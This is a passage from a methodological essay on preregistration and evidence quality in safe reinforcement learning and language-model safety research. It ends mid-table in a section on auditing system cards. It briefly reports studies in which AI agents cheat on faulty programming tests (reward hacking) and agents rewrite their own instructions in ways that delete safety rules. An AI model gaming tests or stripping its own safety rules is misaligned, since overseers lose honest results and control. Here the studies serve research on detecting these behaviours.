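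Authors would find it harder to overlook a gap if checklist questions required a number. They could state how many training runs they started for each method, how many they used for tuning, and how many produced each figure in the results. These numbers would cover much of the tuning report described earlier, and an auditor could check them against the run logs, which isn't possible with a bare "yes".

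### Two proposals from 2026

Outsiders can score papers instead of relying on authors to assess their own. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes scoring papers on eight principles, with 0 for a practice that is absent, 1 for one that is partly present and 2 for one that fully meets the standard. Requirements increase with the stakes. Someone exploring an idea only has to label conjectures, list uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a system has to meet all eight.

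Navaie applied the scoring system to eight well-known papers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The table gives the average scores for five of the principles. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

| Subject of the papers | Papers | Full reporting | Claims match evidence | Independent verification | Red-teaming | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
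| Learning from human preferences | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming and safety evaluation | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Inner workings of models | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Resistance to attacks | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Across all eight principles, the papers averaged about 4 points out of 16. Every paper scored zero on full reporting and on uncertainty. The top score for full reporting requires a primary outcome named in advance, and uncertainty requires a structured list of assumptions and possible failures. Navaie's summary says independent verification scored near zero in all groups, but the table contradicts this. The group average was zero only for red-teaming and safety evaluation.

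This was a test of the scoring system, not a survey of the field. Navaie chose the papers as illustrations and did most of the scoring. A second person scored three of them and gave the same score in about 20 of 24 cases. That agreement is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that other assessors would agree.

In a separate pilot, Navaie looked for simpler signs of good practice in ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample was only ten papers, the true share of alignment papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%.

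To stop authors from filling in forms without changing what they do, Navaie recommends random spot checks and a lottery that selects some important claims for independent testing. A few checks can uncover a widespread problem. If 20 out of 100 safe RL papers contained a false answer about tuning, thorough checks of ten random papers would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. Navaie has not yet tested whether the scheme improves research, and proposes a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts it for one group of projects but not another.

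Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, proposes an evidence card for reinforcement learning systems that recommend treatments or allocate medical staff. Researchers usually can't let an untrained agent experiment on patients, so they train it on past medical records and then estimate how patients would have fared under its policy. Estimation methods can disagree, so an author could report whichever one favours the new policy. Zhao asks for at least two kinds of estimate on the card where possible, and treats disagreement between them as a result in its own right.

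Several other entries on Zhao's card would suit safe RL. Researchers would test policies on records not used for tuning and show how the results change when they alter the weights in the reward. They would name the most demanding test the policy has undergone, from an analysis of old records to monitored use in a hospital. They would also document the policies they rejected during development, which version 1.2 of the machine learning checklist does not cover. An editor would still need the run logs to check that the list of rejected policies was complete. The card is a proposal, and there are no results yet from applying it to papers.

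## A preregistered safety evaluation of language models

Safety researchers have already applied several of medicine's research practices to language models. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured whether the software around a model changes how safe the model appears. Gringras filed hypotheses and an analysis plan on a public registry and removed clues to the source of each response before a judge scored it. The paper came out in March 2026, and a revised version from October corrects many of the figures, so readers can see which results the registered plan kept from changing.

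A scaffold is software that takes the user's question, may rewrite it or split it up, calls the model one or more times and assembles the final answer. Most safety benchmarks send each question straight to the model, so their scores may not apply to products that use a scaffold.

### The design and the registered predictions

Gringras compared direct questioning with three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in a loop of up to five rounds. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first copy can then revise. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into parts, separate calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers.

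Gringras tested one model from each of six companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered 2,617 questions in all four ways, which gives 62,808 responses. The questions came from four sources:

- BBQ (800 questions), which tests for social bias
- TruthfulQA (817), which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions
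- a sycophancy set (500), which tests whether a model agrees with an opinion just because the user holds it
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500), which test whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones

A program scored the first three, which are multiple-choice. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the refusals after software removed model names and traces of the scaffold.

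Gringras registered four hypotheses: that scaffolds change the share of safe responses, that the change differs between models, that it differs between benchmarks, and that safety falls as scaffolds become more complex. The data supported the first three. The fourth passed its trend test, but safety fell mainly under map-reduce, where 65.5% of responses were safe, compared with about 72% to 73% for direct questioning, ReAct and multi-agent.

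With this many responses, a general prediction of some difference is unlikely to fail. The four specific predictions about benchmarks were riskier, and only one came true. The multi-agent scaffold reduced sycophancy, as predicted, by 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolds did not reliably make models choose "unknown" more often on BBQ. The multi-agent scaffold was also expected to increase refusals of harmless requests, but they fell slightly, from 16.1% to 13.9%. The last prediction was that TruthfulQA scores would stay the same, but they dropped by almost 20 points under map-reduce. Gringras reported all three failures, which would have been easy to leave out without a public list of predictions.

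### An average that hides opposite effects

An equivalence test can show that two conditions are alike. A non-significant difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a large difference. The researcher first names the largest difference that would not matter, in this case 2 percentage points. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a drop of 2 points or more and a rise of 2 points or more. The conditions count as equivalent if both are ruled out, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2. A safe RL author could use this test to support a claim that two methods have practically the same cost.

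| Change in safe responses, compared with direct questioning | March version (95% interval) | October version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.2) | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | −0.6 (−1.3 to 0.0) | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold both pass the equivalence test. In the October version, both also have a statistically significant effect, so the drop is probably real but smaller than the registered margin. Map-reduce causes about one extra unsafe response in every 14 questions (1 divided by 0.073).

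The results for each benchmark are much less reassuring:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

Only four of the 12 comparisons in this table pass the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold is "equivalent" to direct questioning on average only because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of a 7.55-point loss on BBQ. An author who registers a test on the pooled score alone can therefore follow the plan and still call a scaffold harmless when it makes one kind of harm clearly worse.

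Part of the map-reduce loss comes from how the scaffold handles multiple-choice questions. When it splits a question into parts, it usually drops the answer options. Gringras found option markers in only 0 to 4% of the inputs to the calls that answer the parts. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions, but none for Llama 4.

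### How scoring created and reversed effects

An early version of the paper did not use the registered judge for refusals. It used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Such a program can misread a long answer full of reasoning as partial compliance. Gringras later returned to the registered judge and compared the two methods on five exploratory findings. These are the four with simple numbers:

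| Exploratory finding | Keyword program | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals of harmless requests under map-reduce | −15.3 points | −13.7 points |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests | −14.2 points | +3.6 points |
| Intermediate calls that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the first finding stays roughly the same under both methods. The second disappears, the third changes direction, and the fourth shrinks from 160 of 407 calls to 18. Using the keyword program, Gringras could have reported that scaffolds cause several alarming changes in behaviour, even though most of those changes came from the scoring.

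The judge is probably more accurate. A second language model, Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 94.7% of 3,451 paired labels. But two language models can make the same mistakes, so a large check by human readers would be stronger evidence.

Multiple-choice scoring caused similar problems. Gemini's score under ReAct is 1.6 points lower than with direct questioning if unreadable answers count as unsafe, and 0.6 points higher if they are excluded. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before it settles on one, so taking the last answer letter in its response instead of the first raised its BBQ accuracy in one test from 76.7% to 93.0%.

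In a side experiment with commercial agent software, the scoring program mistook the "I" in "I can determine that" for an answer letter. This produced a 48-point gap between two products, which fell to 15 points after Gringras fixed the scoring. Gringras found the error by reading the raw responses, which preregistration does not require.

### Twenty-nine choices and nine deviations

A specification curve shows how much a result depends on how the data are analysed. The researcher lists the defensible options for each analysis choice, runs every combination, and plots the results in order of size. If the effect appears in nearly all of them, it doesn't depend on one convenient choice.

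Gringras registered 29 choices to vary, covering scoring, the statistical model, the data, the removal of clues before scoring, and configuration. Even two options for each would give more than 500 million combinations, so the plan called for 1,000 to 2,000 of them. The March version describes 384 combinations "crossing 29 researcher degrees of freedom". In October, Gringras acknowledged that these 384 vary only nine of the 29 choices and that the main curve varies only three.

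The main curve covers 18 combinations of three benchmark selections, three model selections, and two ways to treat unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in all 18, which is good evidence that the drop does not depend on those three choices. The effect was significant in 15 of 18 for the multi-agent scaffold and 12 of 18 for ReAct. But all 18 score refusals the same way, and changing that method had reversed or erased other findings.

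The March version also lists the departures from the registered plan:

| Item | Registered | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark instructions | In the system prompt, which sets a model's general behaviour | In the user's message |
| Refusal scoring | Language model as judge | Keyword program at first, then the registered judge |
| Multi-agent revisions | At most one | At most two |
| ReAct tools | Calculator, text search and scratchpad | None |
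| Specification curve | 1,000 to 2,000 combinations | 18 main and 384 exploratory |
| Main statistical model | Mixed model, with a separate baseline for each question | Logistic regression with errors grouped by question |
| Maximum answer length | 1,024 tokens (word pieces) direct, 2,048 with a scaffold | 1,024 for all, by mistake |
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral added |
| Main dataset | Not specified | Short prompts only |

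Some of these are harmless; adding Mistral, for example, did not change the conclusions. The length limit is more worrying, because it gave the scaffolds half the planned space, and a response cut off before the final answer can count as unsafe. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 0.3% under direct questioning. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss from 14.7 to 10.7 points. Gringras does not report how many of those answers the limit cut off.

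The choice of short prompts may also have affected the main result. In a small pilot, DeepSeek using map-reduce scored 33.3% on TruthfulQA with short prompts and 69.7% with long ones. The plan did not specify a prompt length, and the main analysis covers only short prompts, with which map-reduce had done worse in the pilot. This doesn't show that Gringras chose short prompts for that reason, but registering the choice in advance would have removed the doubt.

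Gringras wrote in March that all deviations were decided before or during data collection. This is doubtful for the statistical model, because Gringras replaced the registered one when the software failed to fit it, which could happen only once there were data. The March text mentions ten deviations, but the table lists nine. The table also omits the replacement of the sycophancy questions after early data collection had begun, which Gringras mentions elsewhere.

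### What changed between March and October

The October version analyses 60,112 responses, 2,696 fewer than the March version. About 2,000 of the missing responses are sycophancy answers that Gringras had attributed to Gemini 3 Pro but that came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The biggest correction concerns a follow-up study that Gringras added after seeing the main results. The study gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. In March, Gringras reported that models scored 16.2 points higher on BBQ in open-ended form. By October, the reported gap was 4.8 points, entirely because the multiple-choice score had risen from 83.0% to 94.3%. Gringras first attributed 76% of the gap to questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, but later attributed only 21% to them.

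The March version also presents as a key finding that scaffolds have almost no effect once the question format is held constant. But the October version discloses that every "map-reduce" call received the full question. The experiment therefore could not test what happens when a scaffold splits a question up.

A second registered trial was supposed to use new questions, but Gringras later found that all 600 were already in the main dataset. Gringras also found that the reported results were not based on the registered tests, and now calls those results descriptive. In March, Gringras described 18 checks of the scoring as specified in advance and reported 15 clean passes. In the October version, Gringras treats the follow-up checks of scoring and evasion as exploratory and no longer gives an overall count.

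Gringras links the registration, code and data from a public project page, so readers can check much of this themselves. They can also compare the versions of the paper. In a February 2026 policy brief by Gringras, map-reduce lowers Llama 4's safety by 3.3 points, while in the March paper it raises safety by 0.9 points. Both documents give the same test statistic for differences between models, 511.3, which cannot match both sets of figures.

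For 905 rows in the second judge's file, the verdict can't be traced to a single saved request. The March and October versions also differ on whether ReAct had any tools, which can't be checked without the code and logs. Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the test software and one of the models tested. When Gringras left it out, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points and still highly significant, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds no longer were.

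The map-reduce result held up well, but the explanation for it and the smaller effects did not. The plan did not prevent the errors, but it made several of them easier to recognise.

### Seventeen experiments with forecasts

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) preregistered 17 experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from each other. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking the rules. Before each experiment, Vaid saved a protocol in the project's code repository that fixed the design, sample size, primary outcome, comparisons and analysis code. Pilot runs did not count towards the results, and any amendment had to include a date and a reason.

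Each protocol also contained a prediction interval, a range in which the result should fall. An interval is wrong if the result falls above or below it, so it is easier to refute than a prediction like "more agents will cheat," which is correct whether cheating rises by 5 points or 50.

Working in short rounds of experiments let Vaid follow a surprising exploratory result with a confirmatory test. In the second experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone in the first experiment. Vaid suspected the cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When the third experiment tested this, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated with the sentence in their instructions, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. Medical researchers usually need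 years to get from an exploratory result to a confirmatory test, but safe RL researchers with a fast simulator could do it in days.

Vaid also keeps the confirmatory tests separate from the pooled analysis of all the experiments, which Vaid planned only after running the experiments. The weak point is that the protocols will not be public until a journal publishes the article, so readers cannot yet check what they contain. Even then, a repository that the author controls is weaker evidence of the protocols' dates than a public registry.

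### What a hash proves

Researchers who don't want to reveal a plan early can publish its hash instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file gives a different string. When they later release the plan, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own instructions and may delete safety rules in the process. The researchers froze and hashed each confirmatory prediction, together with its analysis code, before running the test. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven turned out as predicted. The researchers also disclose that they froze three later sets of predictions after seeing related results. Readers need the failures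 as well as the successes to judge how well the theory predicts.

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) went further and hashed in advance the sentences the paper would print for each possible outcome. The study tried to make a small language model use information about cause and effect that it holds internally but ignores. Success required a measure of the model's bias to fall to 0.08 or less, but it fell only from 0.382 to 0.264, and Xun published the failure. Writing the conclusions beforehand prevents an author from describing a missed target as a partial success.

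Xun used MD5, an old hash function for which someone can construct two different files with the same hash. A dishonest author could therefore prepare two plans in advance and reveal whichever one fits the results. A newer function such as SHA-256 prevents this.

A hash can establish a date for a plan only if someone else, such as a registry, holds the hash and can confirm when it arrived. Readers then know that the plan existed by that date and has not changed since. They still don't know how many other plans the author hashed. Five yes-or-no predictions have 32 possible combinations of outcomes, so an author who hashes 32 files, one for each combination, can always reveal one that got all five predictions right. A public list of all of a project's hashes would expose this.

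Neither a hash nor a timestamp can show that the authors had not already run the experiment. Registration has the same weakness when simulations are fast. Xun's final experiments took only 4.22 hours on one consumer graphics card, so a team could easily have the results of such a study before hashing its stated predictions.

A private run before registration matters less if the team then trains agents with new seeds and reports the result whatever it is, because luck in the first run does not carry over. With language models, repeating the run may not be enough. Gringras set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to zero wherever possible. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same answers each time, so a private run on the same questions would reveal most of the registered result in advance. A real test needs questions the team has never used, so the overlap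 in Gringras's second trial matters.

Peer Community in Registered Reports reviews study plans before the research takes place. Its strictest level requires that none of the study's data exist until reviewers have accepted the plan. With simulations, outsiders have to trust the researchers' own declaration that they have met this condition.

Auditors can use spending records to partly check whether a team has reported all its experiments. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 language models on emotional support. They plan to release a cost log and an archive of their calls to the models. The study's roughly 17,800 judged conversations cost about $541. If a model provider's bill were twice what the reported experiments could explain, an auditor would have good reason to ask about the rest. But a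 team could hide runs by using a different account, or its own computers, which would leave no provider bill to compare.

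## A preregistration for a safe-RL comparison, item by item

Psychologists' preregistration forms cover hypotheses, samples, exclusions and statistical tests. A safe RL team would also need to commit to seeds, checkpoints and hyperparameter searches. The team could combine ideas from the several forms researchers have written for machine learning.

### Forms for machine learning

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides a preregistration form for studies that train a model to predict an outcome. It includes an example of how much a result can depend on the way researchers frame the problem. With the same data and model, predictions of whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts are close to 100% accurate, but predictions of the number of reposts explain only about 35% of the variation. Few posts reach ten, so answering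 "no" every time is nearly always right. An author who had tried both versions could publish only the first.

Researchers fill in the form in two stages. Before training, they state the question, the outcome, the input variables, the training and test data, any filtering, the measure of success and the baselines. After training but before testing, they add the final method, its seeds and hyperparameters, any earlier use of the test data, and any changes to their first-stage answers. This lets them develop the model freely and still commit to a final method before testing it.

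Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to one plan, and one wanted to register two versions of the problem. When asked what they would do about a disappointing test score, three described changing the model and reusing the test data, although the form they had just completed was meant to prevent this. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration. The study had no comparison group, so it can show where researchers misunderstand the form but not whether the form makes results more reliable.

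Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), in *The pre-registration experiment*, tried a stricter format at a NeurIPS workshop. They called it preregistration, but Hofman and colleagues point out that it is really the Registered Report, in which reviewers accept a study before its authors run the experiments. The volume of results, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contains 23 papers, at least two of them on reinforcement learning. It includes seven of the workshop's eight contributed talks. The programme also lists the eighth, on how policies converge when some agents are antagonistic, so readers can see that it is missing.

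The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021 and accepted ten proposals, according to *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, the workshop's website. They summarised the earlier positive and negative results in a talk, but its abstract, NeurIPS's *Opening remarks* (2021), gives no figures to compare with those from psychology's Registered Reports. The workshops show that machine learning researchers can preregister studies, but Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe them as small initiatives with few submissions. They also note that AI conferences and journals still do not require preregistration.

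Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, designed a template for studies that treat language models as participants in behavioural experiments. Researchers fill in:

- the exact model versions, settings such as temperature, and limits on answer length and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses
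- which analyses are confirmatory, with the primary outcome, statistical test and decision rule for each
- how they will treat refusals and unreadable answers
- every model and prompt in any robustness check, with a promise to report them all
- rules for any decision that depends on early data
- where they will publish data and code
- a declaration that data collection has not begun

To show why so much detail is necessary, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for handling outliers, which makes 2,430 versions. The results ranged from strongly negative to above 1 on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3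 to 0.6. An author could pick versions that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect.

The range somewhat exaggerates the problem. Each version uses a single question, so part of the spread comes from differences between questions, which most researchers would average out. The highest and lowest of 2,430 results are also a poor guide to how often a typical author would be misled.

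### Two registered training experiments

Researchers have already preregistered experiments in reinforcement learning. In *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, Gözel (2026) trained PPO agents on a control problem where they could not see one of the two relevant variables. Under one training setting the agents lost a good solution, and Gözel suspected that they had stopped exploring too early. Gözel registered the prediction that agents forced to keep exploring would retain the solution in at least three of five seeds, but they retained it in none. The result counted only if two control conditions turned out as expected, and both did.

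The registered rules sorted runs into three categories, but three of the five runs fitted none of them. The prediction failed under any reading, so this gap did not affect the conclusion. Had the result been closer, an author could have interpreted an awkward outcome freely. Gözel recommends that future plans name the fourth outcome.

*Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs and grades the tasks that AI agents train on. The researchers compared a package of three changes with the existing set-up, and fixed the seeds, analysis, stopping rules and possible interpretations before the first pilot run. The package scored 2.33 points lower on average, with an interval from 0.43 to 4.22 points lower. Under the registered rules, the researchers had to conclude that the package was no better, and they could not call the two set-ups equivalent.

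### The completed form

Suppose a team has developed a method, A, and wants to claim that it earns more return than PPO-Lagrangian while meeting a cost limit of 25. The team uses CRAX, the fast simulator, and has so far worked only on the Point Goal and Point Push tasks. It follows Hofman and colleagues' two stages, filing the plan on a public registry before tuning and adding the settings chosen by tuning before testing.

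| Item | What the team registers | Bias it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | On each of three tasks, A's mean episodic cost is below 25 and its mean return is above PPO-Lagrangian's | Outcome switching |
| Pilot history | 14 versions of A and about 300 runs, all on Point Goal and Point Push | Hidden attempts |
| Tasks | Three of CRAX's other six tasks at the easiest level, chosen by a public lottery draw after the team files the winning settings | Favourable tasks |
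| Control | Five PPO runs per task; the next task in the draw replaces any where PPO's mean cost is below 25 | Tasks on which any method looks safe |
| Cost limit | Both methods train with a limit of 20, and the analysis judges them against 25 | Moving the limit |
| Search budget | 20 settings per method, with three tuning seeds on each pilot task | Unequal tuning |
| Choice of setting | Discard settings averaging over 25 on either pilot task, then take the best return as a percentage of PPO's; if none is left, take the lowest cost | Choosing by eye |
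| Test seeds | 30 new seeds per method and task, calculated from the same lottery draw | Lucky or reused seeds |
| Checkpoint | The last one, tested on 1,000 new episodes | Lucky checkpoints |
| Tail measure | Mean cost of the worst 100 episodes; if A's is clearly higher, the abstract will say so | Rare disasters hidden by an average |
| Analysis | One-sided 95% confidence bounds, calculated by a script filed with the plan | Choosing the test afterwards |
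| Verdict | "Supported" if all six tests pass; "contradicted" if any bound shows the opposite; otherwise "inconclusive" | Presenting a failure as a partial success |
| Crashed runs | After a hardware fault, rerun the same seed; if training itself fails, test the last saved checkpoint | Dropping bad runs |
| Deviations | A dated log that the team can add to but not edit, with results under the original plan where possible | Undeclared changes |

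The team trains with a limit of 20 because Lagrangian methods tend to settle close to the limit they are given. A method with a true average cost of exactly 25 would have an upper bound below 25 in only 5% of studies. Training at 20 leaves room for the margin of error, and using the same limit for both methods keeps the comparison fair.

The team chose 30 seeds per task using a power calculation. In the pilot, the standard deviation between seeds was 8 for cost and, for return, 15% of PPO-Lagrangian's average return. With 30 seeds on one task, A has about a 95% chance of passing the cost test if its true cost is 20, and about a 99% chance of passing the return test if its true return is 15% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's. If both are true on every task and the tests are independent, A has about an 83% chance of passing all six. The team doesn't need to correct for running six tests, because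 A must pass every one. If A's true cost or return fails any test's criterion, the chance of a "supported" verdict is at most about 5%.

Thirty seeds also give a 96% chance of including at least one bad run if one run in ten goes wrong. But the standard deviation from the pilot is only an estimate. If it came from ten runs, the true value could be anywhere between 5.5 and 14.6, and it may differ on the new tasks. The team can therefore register a rule like those Vaccaro recommends for staged designs. After 15 seeds, a script prints the standard deviations but not the averages, and the team adds seeds if necessary, up to a total of 60, which is enough for a standard deviation of about 11 in cost. Hiding the averages prevents the team from stopping early because A is ahead.

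The rule for handling crashed runs can determine whether A meets the cost limit. Suppose 27 of A's runs have a cost of 20, and three become unstable and end with a cost of 90. The average of all 30 is 27, which is over the limit. If the team discards the three as technical failures, the average is 20 and A appears safe.

Recent papers already follow several of these rules without preregistering them. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) tunes on seeds 0 to 9 and reports results on seeds 10 to 19. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gives every method 30 trials of 20 seeds each, then trains the winning settings on 50 or 100 new seeds. Its own method has two extra hyperparameters but gets no extra trials.

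*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes on ten seeds, runs the 12 best settings on 300 new ones, and reports the best result. If the reported score comes from those same 300 seeds, luck still inflates it very slightly. With a standard deviation of 8 across seeds, the best of 12 equally good settings would look about 0.75 points better than it is.

The team should also check that the simulator can repeat an episode if it wants to test both methods on identical layouts. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports that Bullet Safety-Gym did not reproduce the starting positions from the supplied seeds, which prevented matching episodes between methods.

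### Objections and replies

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents objections to preregistration from natural language processing as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One argues that many projects have no hypothesis. For example, researchers who examined a multilingual language model found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure, but they could hardly have known beforehand which similarities would matter. The other replies that such work is exploratory and needs no registration.

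That reply is sound as long as exploratory papers do not present their findings as tests. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting them this way makes readers overconfident, because exploratory findings are more likely to be false positives. This supports the earlier suggestion to limit registration in safe RL to papers that claim one method is safer than another. Reviewers might still come to favour registered papers and discourage exploration, and a conference would have to guard against this in its instructions.

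Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only for confirmatory research in areas where society can tolerate little risk, such as medical decisions. They consider it less urgent where others can easily repeat an experiment. Safe RL falls between these cases. A result about a simulated robot is easy to check and hurts nobody if it is wrong, but an engineer may rely on it when choosing a method for a real machine. An easy check also helps only if someone runs it. Several of the Atari rankings that Agarwal and colleagues overturned or weakened had stood for years, although anyone with enough computing power could have tested them.

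A harder problem is that a team can run the whole study first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who wrote that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" of registering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary for such experiments, because their low cost makes it easier to search for a version that works. But Vaccaro's remedies, the pilot history and the signed declaration, depend on the team's honesty.

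The lottery draw in the form provides a stronger safeguard. The team can't have trained on the test seeds, because those seeds did not exist when it filed the plan. Suppose A and PPO-Lagrangian earn equal returns but A was lucky in a private run. On new seeds, A has a 5% chance of passing the return test on each task and a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all three.

Even with new seeds, a team could try every task in private and register only those on which A really is better. The result would replicate, but readers would wrongly expect A to do well on other tasks. If A is better on three of the six remaining tasks, a random draw of three tasks would pick exactly those three only 5% of the time.

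Methods also change during development, sometimes weekly, so a plan written at the start would soon be out of date. The team avoids this by filing the plan only when A is finished. If it then finds a bug, it can record the fix in the log, draw new seeds and run both methods again. Vaccaro concedes that a strict plan sometimes makes researchers report an analysis they later consider second-best. In that case they can report both analyses and explain which one they prefer.

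Hofman and colleagues agree that standard tasks leave researchers fewer choices, but safe RL benchmarks still leave many. An author who reports three of CRAX's eight tasks can choose them in 56 ways. With five measures of harm (the mean, the worst tenth, the share of episodes over the limit, the longest violation and the cost rate), three checkpoint rules and three cost limits, there are 2,520 possible headline results, slightly more than the number of versions in Vaccaro's experiment. Many of these results would be similar, but an author needs only one that favours the new method.

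Filing a plan is free, so the main burden for a small laboratory is the number of runs. The form requires 240 tuning runs, 180 test runs and 15 control runs. At the 13 minutes per run used earlier for CRAX, all 435 take about four days on one graphics processor. On a simulator 25 times slower, they would take 14 weeks. A laboratory without that much computing time can register a smaller claim. With five seeds on one task and the same standard deviation, A's measured cost would have to be below about 17 to pass, so the team would train with a lower cost limit and accept some loss of return.

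Søgaard and colleagues also worry that a richer group could read a registered plan and finish the study first. Some registries prevent this by letting teams keep a plan private until they publish. But this privacy also hides plans the team abandons, so the registry should at least show how many plans each team has filed.

Reviewers might not compare the paper with the plan, because it can take hours, as it did for the COMPare auditors, who had to match outcomes described in different words. A safe RL team can file the plan as the configuration files and analysis script that run the study. A reviewer who has the cost and return of every test episode can then run the registered script on them and see in minutes whether it gives the numbers in the paper. The reviewer would still have to judge any deviations from the plan, and could not detect fabricated data without repeating some of the runs.

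### Letting someone else run the test

A conference could go further and run the final comparison itself. Hofman and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for prediction problems, in which an organiser publishes the training data but keeps the answers to the test set secret. In safe RL, authors would submit code and settings, and the organisers would train each method on tasks that no author had seen. The organisers would tune PPO-Lagrangian once, with a published search budget, and reuse its results for every paper.

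With 30 seeds on three tasks, each new method needs 90 runs, which take about 20 hours on one graphics processor at CRAX's speed. The runs for one hundred papers, with one new method each, would take about eight days on ten graphics processors. An author could not choose the tasks, seeds, metric or checkpoint after seeing results, or neglect the baseline.

The organisers would have to limit each team to one submission. Otherwise a team could enter 20 slight variations of its method and publish the luckiest. Code that works on a team's computers may fail on the organisers', and a good method could fail on a robot with unfamiliar sensors for reasons unrelated to safety. The test would exclude methods that need human demonstrations, a particular driving simulator or a physical robot. It is also stricter than many papers require, because it measures whether one group of settings works on new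 tasks, whereas an engineer with a single robot would tune for that robot.

Registering only the final comparison is therefore the better general rule. It leaves development unrestricted, works with any simulator or robot, and needs no organiser. Secret tasks would be most useful for papers that claim a method is safe across many tasks, since authors can't convincingly support that claim with tasks they chose themselves.

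## Safety results reported by the companies that build the models

The companies that build the largest language models publish safety results on their own websites, so a conference cannot reject these results as it can a safe RL paper. They usually publish them in a system card, a report on how the developer tested a new model and what it found. Many of these companies have also published a frontier safety framework. In it, a company names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable ("frontier") models, defines how much of each ability is too much, and says what it will do if a model reaches that level.

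The framework resembles a trial protocol, and the system card resembles the published trial report. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a group that tests AI models, found that 12 companies have rules for updating their frameworks, but only eight have conditions for halting development. Readers can sometimes easily check that a company set a threshold before reporting assessments against it. Google DeepMind (2025) updated the account of its framework in April 2026 to add a new kind of threshold, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included assessments against it six months later.

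### One framework and one system card

An auditor could check OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) against its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as COMPare checked papers against their protocols. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is rated High if it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, and Critical if it creates a new kind. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for speeding up AI research.

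The table follows COMPare's rule that a declared change counts as correct. It covers one pair from one company, so it illustrates the method but can't show how developers behave in general.

| Item | Earlier record | System card | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
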